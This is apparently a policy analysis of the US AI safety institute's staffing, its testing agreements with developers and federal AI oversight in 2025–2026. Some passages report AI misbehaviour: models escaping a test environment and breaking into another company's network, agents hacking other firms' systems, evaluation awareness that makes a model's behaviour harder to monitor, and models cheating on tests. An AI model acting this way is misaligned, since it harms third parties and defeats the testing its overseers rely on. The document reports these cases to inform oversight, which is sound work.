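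Some people may work at the US institute without appearing in its budget. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to apply through several routes, including federal hiring and guest researcher arrangements, to help carry out the administration's AI Action Plan. Guest researchers can bring current knowledge at little cost to the government, but if they are on loan, their employers can recall them. The invitation shows that the administration wanted the institute to recruit after the first renaming.

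### Independence and influence

Critics of the new arrangement fear that the White House will alter or mute the institute's findings in deference to technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh, who works on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out policy. Others argue that being close to the president could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

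The institute was never fully independent. The Commerce Department created it at Biden's direction, chose its directors and could rewrite its mission with a press release. It was protected from interference mostly because it was part of a scientific agency that had a reputation to keep and was some distance from the people who make AI policy. Informal reporting to the White House reduces that distance, even if nobody interferes with a result.

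The critics' fear has some basis, because the institute had stopped publishing its model assessments by August. But the halt came before the informal reporting arrangement, which the Associated Press described as recent, so the arrangement probably did not cause it. White House officials could still have influenced the decision, given Lutnick's invitation in April. Khanna asked the department about reports that somebody had blocked the institute from publishing.

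The strongest argument for closeness to the White House is influence. A testing team inside a measurement agency can find a dangerous capability but struggle to reach anyone who can act on it. Kratsios and Cairncross can take such a finding to the president. As in Gailmard and Patty's model, that influence also gives specialists a reason to stay. This benefit depends on the White House wanting accurate results. Testers who learn that officials welcome only reassuring results would lose the influence that gave them a reason to stay.

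The argument about money is weaker. The reports of closer White House control included no increase in the institute's $10 million budget. The institute could also attract powerful advocates while it still reported through the Commerce Department, since OpenAI had asked policymakers by August to give it more money and support.

Car safety is a useful comparison, which the Associated Press also makes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, sets national standards and routinely publishes its test results, so drivers and manufacturers can see when one is missing. Like the institute, it is part of a cabinet department, under leaders the president appoints. AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact in September 2026 under which Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing", and the administration has not said how it will check their compliance.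 If the institute's test results go only to the White House, they may well improve the president's decisions, but nobody outside will be able to tell when he has ignored them.

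## Where departing US experts went

Of the seven people who led the US institute in April 2024, only one is known to have gone on to work for a frontier developer. Such moves attract the most attention because the institute tests those companies' models. Two of the others went to non-profits, one returned to his university and one now works at another federal agency. It is unclear what the other two did next.

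### Thirteen officials and their next jobs

The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named the seven leaders before any of them left. The table also includes two later officials of the institute and four people from Biden's White House, three of whom worked for the National Security Council.

| Person | Government role | Left | Next employer | Kind of destination | Evidence |
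|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US institute | 5 February 2025 | Anthropic | Frontier developer | Her own biography |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, US institute | Stopped being technical lead at an unknown date; still an adviser in September 2026 | Alignment Research Center; also on the OpenAI Foundation's board | Non-profit | His own page and the foundation's |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer, US institute | By 10 March 2025 | Brookings Institution | Non-profit | Employer's announcement |
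| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer, US institute | Unknown | National Science Foundation, on loan from the University of Southern California | Another government post | University's page |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser, US institute | 17 January 2025 | Stanford University | University | His own account |
| Mara Campbell | Acting chief operating officer, US institute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
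| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement, US institute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Conrad Stosz | Head of policy, US institute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Chris Fall | Director, US institute | 20 July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Tarun Chhabra | Technology coordinator, National Security Council | 2025 | Anthropic | Frontier developer | Conference biography |
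| Ben Buchanan | Special adviser on AI, White House | Unknown | Anthropic, as an adviser | Frontier developer | One press report |
| Benjamin Della Rocca | Staff, National Security Council | Unknown | Anthropic | Frontier developer | Watchdog's report |
| Kristine Lee | Staff, National Security Council | Unknown | Anthropic | Frontier developer | Watchdog's report |

Kelly joined Anthropic in March 2025, according to The Daily Beast, at most eight weeks after leaving the institute. As director, she had overseen the institute's first testing agreement with the company. In *At Anthropic, we believe that AI can increase nonprofit capacity* (Kelly, 2025), she describes helping charities use the company's Claude models for work such as fundraising and administration. Her new job has little to do with testing.

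Tabassi had been a civil servant for more than 25 years, under presidents of both parties, and was the lead author of NIST's widely used guide to managing AI risks. Brookings (2025) announced her appointment as a director on 30 January, ten days after Trump took office. Choosing a director usually takes longer than that, so she was probably considering the move before the new administration had done anything to NIST.

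Christiano is the hardest to classify. He now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit he founded before joining the institute, which studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. He describes himself on his website as the institute's former technical lead under its first two names, so he must have stayed in that post until after it was renamed in June 2025. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across the company. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

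Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his work for the institute in the past tense. But the foundation called him a current adviser and announced that he would recuse himself from the institute's work on OpenAI and from all of its model evaluations. He would not need to do so if he had already left.

The departures of Campbell, Latonero and Stosz are unconfirmed. Stosz came to the institute on a temporary assignment from the White House budget office and took a permanent post there in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. His later career is unclear.

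### How far to trust the count

Five of the thirteen work for or advise a frontier developer, all of them Anthropic. This overstates both how often departing experts join frontier developers and Anthropic's share of those who do, because of how people were selected for the table. The seven leaders were on a list drawn up before they left, so they are included wherever they went. The four White House officials are included because journalists, conference organisers or campaigners wrote about their work with Anthropic, and a colleague who went back to a law firm would have attracted much less notice.

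The largest collection of names comes from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that opposes officials' moves into the AI industry. By 3 August 2026 it had found 98 former senior Biden officials in the industry, which it defined to include chip makers, lobbying groups and some venture capital firms. According to its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), researchers searched for former officials who already worked for AI companies or sat on their boards. They did not follow a complete group of officials, so the tracker cannot show what share of Biden's staff went into AI.

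The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts more former Biden officials at OpenAI (22) than at Anthropic (14), Meta (nine) or Palantir (three), which sells data software to the Pentagon and other agencies. The project gives no departure dates, so some of these people may have left while Biden was still president. Most of those it names now work on national security, public policy or government business, and none of them had tested models for the government. The companies seem to have hired them mainly for their knowledge of Washington.

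Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, studied the council that coordinates the use of AI across federal agencies. They identified 17 members under Biden and nine under Trump, and no name appears on both lists. Some of this turnover would follow any election, since the Biden list includes cabinet members such as Antony Blinken. Other members may have left the council but kept their agency jobs. The study does not trace where the former members went.

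All of this evidence also overrepresents Democratic administrations. Fall is the only person in the table who joined the institute under Trump, and the watchdog tracks only Biden's officials.

### The people who ran the tests

The table has little information about ordinary technical staff. In a March 2025 talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) recalled a staff retreat the previous summer with 20 to 25 people. The table includes eight people who worked at the institute that year, and Christiano is the only one whose announced duties included designing and running tests. At least a dozen people are therefore missing, probably including most of the testers, and no public staff list exists to help trace them.

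Reich thought that the vast majority of the staff hired under Biden were still at the institute in March 2025. He believed that a few people besides Kelly and himself had left, but by choice. His information was second-hand, since he had been gone for nearly two months, but it fits the report that NIST dismissed no technical staff that month. The institute apparently kept most of its testers in the first weeks of the new administration, though it lost several leaders.

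There is much less evidence for later months. Press reports of later departures give no numbers, and the federal personnel records used to count departing technologists do not show who hired them next. The share of testers who joined frontier developers could well be higher than the share of their leaders who did, because a developer has more use for someone who can build a hacking test than for a head of international engagement.

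### Why people left

Reich seriously considered staying, but he was on loan from Stanford during his sabbatical and had other projects to finish before he returned to teaching. He also did not know in January what would happen to the institute. Congress had never authorised it or funded it separately, and he described its budget as "couch change" from elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

The threat of dismissal added to the uncertainty. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, judged that the administration's memo on probationary employees would have been an existential threat to the institute. OPM later amended the memo to say that it was not directing agencies to fire those employees. Frazier warned in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (February 2025) that the planned layoffs at NIST would weaken the government's AI capacity and probably delay Trump's own AI goals. NIST then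 dismissed far fewer people than expected, but staff weighing other offers that February could not have known this, so the threat may have driven some away.

A change of mission explains less about why these experts left. The institute got its new mission in June 2025, after Kelly, Reich and Tabassi had gone. They may have expected the change, but none of them gave it as a reason in their public statements. The clearest cases of people resigning over a change of mission were at the US Digital Service.

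### Pay, computing power and access

The main federal pay scale tops out at just under $200,000 a year in 2026. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, to lead its work on severe risks from its own models, at $555,000 plus equity. The salary alone is more than two and a half times the top of the federal scale, and the government cannot offer equity. This is only one advertisement, for a senior job, and most testers would be more junior.

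Pay does not explain the timing of the departures, because industry already paid much more when these people joined. At the 2024 retreat, one of Reich's colleagues thanked the staff for joining the institute when they could have earned much more in industry. Reich objected that they should not need thanking, because they were working for the legitimate institutions of a democratic government on the century's most consequential technology. In Gailmard and Patty's terms, the pay gap stayed roughly the same while staying became less valuable, at least to anyone who doubted that officials would still listen to the results.

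Companies can also offer better working conditions. Many federal employees surveyed by the AI task force in 2024 lacked the tools for AI work. Government testers can use a model before its release only on terms the developer has agreed to, and often only for a short time. The developer's own safety staff can study the model during training and may be able to get it changed.

Kelly writes that Anthropic's mission drew her, along with the belief that AI should benefit more than just the richest organisations. That may well be true, but few people would cite their salary in an article promoting their employer's work, so her account doesn't show how much pay mattered.

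### What the government loses

When a specialist leaves the institute for another agency, the government keeps their skills. Adam Russell has worked for the government on loan at least three times. He helped set up a federal health research agency and then the US institute, according to *Adam Russell*, a biography from the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California. He now leads a programme at the National Science Foundation, where his experience of starting public bodies remains useful.

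The government loses relatively little when an expert on loan returns to a university. Stanford paid Reich's salary, and Stanford's *Rob Reich* shows him back as a professor working on ethics, policy and technology. The government could borrow him again or ask his advice. Tabassi's departure was a larger loss. She can still publish and advise from Brookings, but NIST no longer has daily access to her quarter-century of experience getting companies, scientists and officials to agree on standards.

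A tester who joins a non-profit evaluator may keep supplying evidence to the government. One is METR, which took over a model-testing project that Christiano had started. The tester might even inform the public better there, since the US institute no longer publishes its model assessments. But a non-profit also depends on developers for early access to models, and it usually cannot use classified information about weapons or cyberattacks. It chooses its own research questions, which may not be the ones officials need answered. Nobody in the table is known to have joined such an evaluator, although Geoffrey Irving left the UK institute to start a non-profit, as he explains in *Reflections on AISI*.

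The risk is greatest when a tester joins a company whose models the government tests. The UK institute, for example, kept private most of the hacking challenges it used to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and developers cannot prepare a model for challenges they have not seen. A former tester could weaken such tests without revealing any questions by suggesting that the company train on similar problems, which would make the model's score a poor guide to its general ability. She would also know which dangers the government does not test for. The government can write new tests, but that takes time from the few people who remain.

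A tester may also have seen rival companies' models before release and learned their weaknesses. Even if confidentiality rules forbid her to share this knowledge, it could still influence her advice. The prospect of a job at an AI company could also affect her work before she leaves, since a harsh report might offend a future employer. These risks fade as models and tests change, and they are still hypothetical in the US, because none of the people in the table who went to Anthropic is known to have run tests.

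Christiano has promised to stay out of the institute's evaluations of every developer's models. This prevents him from shaping the government's judgement of OpenAI while he helps oversee the company, but he still knows how the institute tests models. The promise also means that the institute can ask its former technical lead for advice on other matters, but not on the evaluations he used to lead.

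### Former officials as partners

When government testers move to AI companies, better cooperation between the two may make up for some of the government's loss. Former testers know why the government wants access to a model several weeks before release, and can explain it to colleagues who see it only as a delay. They also know which results should alarm officials and whom to call about them. Reich argues that voluntary testing already serves companies' interests, because it lets them say that outsiders have checked their models and may protect them if something goes wrong. A company that agrees needs staff who can make the tests work.

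Former testers could also improve the companies' own safety work. Reich complains that the field has no common standard for red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults, and that each company invents its own version. Someone who has spent a year making government tests repeatable could do the same for a developer's tests. The OpenAI Foundation says Christiano's experience will strengthen its oversight, a claim that is self-interested but plausible. The institute cannot block a release, so he may have more influence over OpenAI's safety decisions from its committee than he had in government.

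The Revolving Door Project sees the hiring as a way to win contracts and weaken regulation. It notes that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI $2.22 million, excluding payments to outside firms. These sums do not show that former officials did the lobbying, but some former officials hold jobs that are clearly commercial or political. Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government, and Joel Meyer, who set up the first AI task force at Homeland Security, runs Anthropic's work with civilian agencies. The argument that former staff make better partners is convincing for testers who join a safety team but much weaker for officials whose job is to win government business.

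A former official's contacts may be worth little to a company after an election changes who is in power, but knowledge of how to test a model is useful under any president. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic's recruitment of former Biden staff aggravated Trump officials who worked on AI. By June 2025 the company was close to hiring a Republican as its chief lobbyist, after searching for months. Officials can also be suspicious of people who move from AI companies into government, which is apparently why the Commerce Department dropped Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as the institute's director.

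## Whether testing agreements with AI companies survived

The US institute's testing agreements outlasted the administration that negotiated them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024. Both had been renegotiated and were still in force in May 2026, by which time the institute had signed agreements with three more developers. But an agreement does not guarantee that the institute tests any particular model. Since June 2026 the government has had a second way to get access to unreleased models, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) has the main role and the institute has almost none.

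### What an agreement contains

Each agreement is a memorandum of understanding between the institute and one company. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlined the terms of the first two on 29 August 2024. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and each company would jointly research how to measure a model's abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

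Access to a model is most useful before release, when the developer can still fix a fault easily or hold the model back. Access after release lets testers check whether a fix has worked and study uses that nobody foresaw.

Developers normally insist on confidentiality because an unreleased model is a trade secret and a detailed account of its weaknesses could help an attacker. NIST did not announce the confidentiality terms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The institute chose to publish reports on its first two tests, and it could stop publishing its assessments in 2026 without breaking its agreements.

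A memorandum of this kind records what both sides intend to do and does not normally bind them like a contract. The institute cannot make a developer hand over a model, repair a fault or wait for the results. NIST announced no expiry date and no penalty for leaving. Either side could withdraw formally, but a developer could also stop offering its models, which would be much harder for outsiders to detect.

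In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, cites a Financial Times report that the decision worried British officials. The institute had tested Anthropic's models before release since 2024, but this did not give it a right to test later ones.

### From the first tests to the renegotiation

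The 2024 agreements quickly led to testing. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet less than eight weeks after NIST announced the agreements, and the American and British institutes had already tested it together. They also tested OpenAI's o1 before its release that December.

NIST had said the agreements built on Biden's AI order and on voluntary commitments developers had made to him. But the agreements were between the institute and the companies, so President Trump's revocation of the order did not cancel them.

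The institute continued testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* put the total at more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST did not break the total down by year, but most of the evaluations probably took place under Trump. The first agreements came less than five months before he returned to office. To finish even half of the 40 in that time, the new institute would have needed to complete about four a month, and it published only two in the whole period.

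The total includes assessments made after release as well as before, and several evaluations may concern the same model. It is good evidence that testing continued, but it does not show how many new models the institute assessed before release.

Before May 2026, the institute renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson described the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic as "ongoing" under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

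Anthropic's agreement survived even the company's conflict with the Pentagon, which suggests that the agreements did not depend on goodwill between a company and the administration.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of companies to five. The previous day, news reports had said the administration was considering closer oversight of AI models and might require clearance before release. Axios called the new agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier emphasis on rapid innovation without guardrails. They were less of a change for the institute, which had been doing this kind of work since 2024.

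Like the first two, the new agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. NIST also described working arrangements that it had not mentioned in 2024:

- Developers frequently supply models with some or all of their safeguards removed.
- Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that the institute convenes.
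- Testing can take place in classified settings.

Testers need a version of the model without safeguards to measure how dangerous it is, because refusals hide what it can do. If a model refuses 95 of 100 hacking tasks, it can complete at most five, however skilled it is. If someone later finds a jailbreak that stops the refusals, it may complete 60. Testers also need the protected version to measure how well the safeguards contain the danger.

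NIST also changed its description of the agreements' purpose, shifting the emphasis from safety research across a range of risks in 2024 to national security and a clear government understanding of international AI competition in 2026. Voluntary product improvements remained among the aims, so developers could still expect something useful in return for access.

### Which models the institute tested

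The joint reports of 2024 identify each model and explain how the two institutes tested it, but the total of 40 comes with no such details. Several of the institute's known evaluations under Trump were of Chinese models (DeepSeek's, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3). These evaluations show that the institute still had people who could run tests, but not whether its agreements worked, because none of the five companies is Chinese and testers can study a released model without its developer's help.

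For American models, developers' system cards, the technical reports that companies issue with new models, are a further source of evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, and its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 both describe "pre-deployment evaluations". In a testing agreement that phrase means tests by the government, but in these cards it includes the company's own assessments under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. A card is evidence of a government test only if it identifies the government body and makes clear that the body had the model before release.

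Which version the testers had also matters. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable is on general sale with extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. A government team that tested only Fable would learn a good deal about Anthropic's safeguards but much less about the model's ability to break into a network.

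An agreement can still be working even if a company releases a model untested. The 2024 memoranda covered "major new models". Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already released, so the company and the institute might reasonably have decided to spend their time on something else.

Advance access is also less useful when it is brief or limited. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, limits what its alignment results can show. It also reported that Astra's behaviour was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A government tester with a few days and an ordinary user's access would struggle to tell whether such a model behaves well only when it is being tested.

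NIST's total stops in early May 2026. It may include models that were unreleased then and came out over the summer, such as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were in use by 12 June. But it doesn't show whether the institute had early access to models that developers finished later, including those released in November. The evidence for continued access is therefore strong up to May and much weaker after that.

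### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that created a separate route to unreleased models. The text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gives the work to three departments: the Treasury, the Pentagon acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The framework was to work as follows:

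1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides, using a threshold based on the classified tests.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

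The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered five would still comply with the framework. The period also ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Anthropic, for instance, released Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. With such a release, the government would have to finish testing before the partners got the model if it wanted to influence what they received, but it could continue testing before any wider release.

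Participation is voluntary under Trump's order, which does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. The Congressional Research Service warned that this approach could leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order provided no new money and left the resources for benchmarking unclear. Gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems could also make those systems a target.

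Trump's order does not name the US institute. The three departments must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, when they design the tests and the framework. The NSA's director must consult other bodies before deciding whether a model is covered, but not NIST or the Commerce Department. The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, but the order left it with at best an indirect say in how other agencies would conduct theirs.

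There are good reasons for choosing the NSA. It knows how foreign governments attack computer networks, has secure facilities, and does not depend on an institute that spends $10 million a year and keeps losing its directors. But the May agreements already allowed classified testing with evaluators from other agencies, so the NSA could have worked through the institute. Instead, developers now deal with two government bodies and may think it is enough to satisfy the more powerful one.

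That would leave no one testing for some dangers, because the order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking might fall below the NSA's threshold, and the government would then have to rely on the institute's agreements to examine it in advance.

Critics also object to how much the order leaves to one official. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert who could catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which take no money from the developers, act as independent assessors. This would add time and cost to a process that lasts 30 days at most, but the criticism is sound, because classified tests are hard to check even when different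 bodies write and apply them.

### How voluntary the arrangements are

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department invoked a rarely used power to restrict two of Anthropic's models. According to a letter from five senators published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), the department told Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI also limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration.

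The department cited a national security concern, later described as a narrow jailbreak finding. The senators did not say who had found the jailbreak, and they asked what role the institute, the NSA and other bodies play in such decisions. The answer matters for testing agreements because the institute belongs to the same department. A developer that hands over a model without safeguards expects a private report and a chance to fix any problems. If it thinks a bad result could lead to an overnight ban, it may offer less access or delay it.

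The threat of sudden restrictions could instead give a company good reason to let officials see a model early and to settle any objections before customers depend on it. Anthropic may have learned either lesson from June. In both cases, its decision would depend mostly on its view of the administration and little on the agreement's terms.

The senators wanted Congress to replace this case-by-case approach with a public process set out in law. They also described a July incident in which models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation at OpenAI and broke into another company's network. No agreement about releases would have prevented it, because testing shortly before release comes too late for a danger that appears while the developer is still experimenting.

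### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Trump responded on 29 September with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document he called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards.

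The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and to try to stop their tools from hacking other systems in unintended ways. These commitments respond directly to the summer's incidents, and they cover a risk that earlier government tests might have missed, since those tests examined what a model could do for a malicious user. But in the reported terms the companies did not promise the government access to their models. A company could satisfy the accord by using an auditor it chooses and pays, without involving the institute.

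The accord and the testing agreements also cover different companies. Microsoft has a testing agreement but is not one of the accord's six signatories. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but do not appear in the institute's announcements of 2024 or May 2026.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei's description is better, because the document refers vaguely to future laws or regulations but has no mechanism to enforce its promises.

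On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton leads it, and its members include Scott Kupor; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President J.D. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. None of these six works for the Commerce Department.

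The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press. Its announced tasks are to coordinate federal work on AI and to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. They do not include running tests, so the force will need results from the NSA, the institute or the companies. The White House has separately asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI's risks, ABC News reported in November.

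| Arrangement | Who takes part | Government access to models | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements of August 2024 | The institute, OpenAI, Anthropic | Before and after release | Safety research across a range of risks |
| Agreements as of May 2026 | The institute and those two companies, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | National security |
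| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | The Treasury, the NSA, CISA and any willing developer | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Cyber capabilities |
| White House accord, September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | None in the reported terms | Company controls and outside audits |

All four arrangements are voluntary.

### What continued and what changed

The institute rewrote its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic but never announced an end to them, and the number of companies with agreements rose from two to five. As formal commitments, the agreements are in a stronger position than when Biden left office.

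Access probably also improved, at least until May 2026. Developers were supplying models with fewer safeguards, and more agencies could take part. Some of this may not have been new, since NIST's brief 2024 announcement could have omitted these details. After May, the NSA's growing role makes it harder to tell whether a developer that cooperates with the government still cooperates with the institute.

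There was much less continuity among the people involved. Elizabeth Kelly left five months after announcing the first agreements, and Chris Fall resigned eleven weeks after announcing the new ones. Most of the technical staff seem to have stayed at first, but Paul Christiano, the former technical lead, has since withdrawn from all model evaluations. A company that signed an agreement in 2024 may now be dealing with testers who had no part in the first evaluations.

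The scope of the testing shifted with the institute's mission, from safety in general towards national security. Many of the tests would be the same either way, since the institute was already measuring AI models' hacking and biology skills in 2024.

Publication has suffered most. The public could learn more in December 2024 than it can now about how a particular new model performed in the government's tests. The institute still releases material that helps other people test models. In October 2026 it was a partner in DualChem, a set of test questions that the AI data company Scale developed to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

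### Why the agreements could outlast their negotiators

A testing agreement is between a government institution and a company, so it remains in place when the officials who negotiated it leave. It also needs no vote in Congress. Ending the agreements would have saved a new administration little money and deprived it of early knowledge of the most capable American models. The Trump administration had an obvious use for that knowledge, since it wanted to compare American models with Chinese ones.

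Developers also had reasons to stay. They could say that outsiders had checked their models, and they received free tests by people with access to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, which few private evaluators can offer. Leaving would have seemed unfriendly to an administration that was also a customer and could restrict their products, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

The agreements were also easy to adapt because they contained general promises of access and research that could serve either administration. A detailed contract that committed the institute to publish reports or study particular harms would have been harder to fit to a new mission, and the new leadership might have cancelled it. The agreements' vagueness helped them survive, but it also lets the institute and a developer do much less under an agreement without breaking it.

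## What a testing body knows and how it loses it

A testing agreement can give the US institute access to a new model, but the institute still needs people who know how to test it. An organisation's technical memory is what it can still do and explain after its staff change. For a testing body, this consists of tests and the software that runs them, records of past results, skill in drawing out a model's abilities, security clearances, and trusted contacts at developers. Some of these survive a departure much better than others.

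### Skill in drawing out a model's abilities

A model's score depends partly on the prompt. For the mathematics tests in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US institute, by then renamed CAISI, used a prompt from the developer that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. A tester who did not know about this prompt would have underrated the model and seen nothing unusual in the results.

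The institute also tends to get lower scores than other evaluators on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. It attributes this to differences in the instructions, the amount of text the model may process, and the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to rule out errors in its own set-up. Testers must also notice when a model cheats, a problem serious enough for NIST to feature an article about it on the institute's home page.

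Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people have but find hard to write down. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded from published descriptions alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one. Governments can also lose knowledge they once had. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that the US nuclear weapons agency no longer knew how to make a material for one of its warheads. The agency had kept few records of the process, and nearly all the experts had retired or left.

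Model testing should be easier to pass on than laser building, because a computer can save every command. The GLM-5.2 assessment has an appendix of settings that another team could copy. But the appendix mostly records what the testers settled on, with little about what they tried first or why it failed. There is no established textbook either. According to NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

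A prompt that works for one model may be useless for the next, so knowledge of particular prompts can go out of date within months. A replacement can also look up the recommended prompt in the developer's documentation. Knowing when to distrust a score stays useful much longer, and a replacement learns this mainly by working beside someone who has seen many suspicious results.

### Tests and software

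The US institute ran its agent tests of GLM-5.2 in Inspect, open-source software that the UK institute built. The US institute also rewrote ExploitBench, a hacking test from Carnegie Mellon University, to run in Inspect. If all the American staff who set up these tests left, Inspect would still exist, and its users elsewhere could help train the new staff. But someone would have to update the tests as models and the software around them changed.

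The tests go out of date quickly. The institute built three sets of mathematics problems from competitions held in 2024 and 2025. By July 2026 all five models in its results table, American and Chinese, scored at least 95 per cent on each set, so the tests could barely distinguish them.

Models still scored from 42 to 80 per cent on PortBench, a test in which they rewrite a program in another programming language. The institute has not released the test, so developers are unlikely to have trained their models on its tasks. GLM-5.2 scored well below Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8.

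When a tester leaves, the files normally stay, but the team may lose unwritten knowledge of which questions have faulty answers or which automatic graders make mistakes. The greater loss is often the ability to write new tests. A body that can't write them might within a year or two be left with old tests that every leading model passes.

### Records of past results

Old results keep their value longer than old tests. The institute combines results from 15 tests and 35 models, using a method from educational testing that treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ. The model's chance of success is

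$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

On the institute's charts, a gap of 400 points between two models means a tenfold difference in the odds of completing a task. If one model has an even chance, a model rated 400 points higher has ten-to-one odds of success, or about a 91 per cent chance.

Tests that are too easy for new models can still help place older models on this scale. The method can also estimate a model's score on a test from a subset of the tasks, as the institute did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on one hacking test. The estimates become less certain with fewer results. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated the model's overall hacking ability from the 41 tasks of ExploitBench alone, which left a wider margin of error than for other models.

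UK AISI also keeps and reuses its test results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests, and a later UK AISI study compares Chinese models with others the institute had tested internally in 2025.

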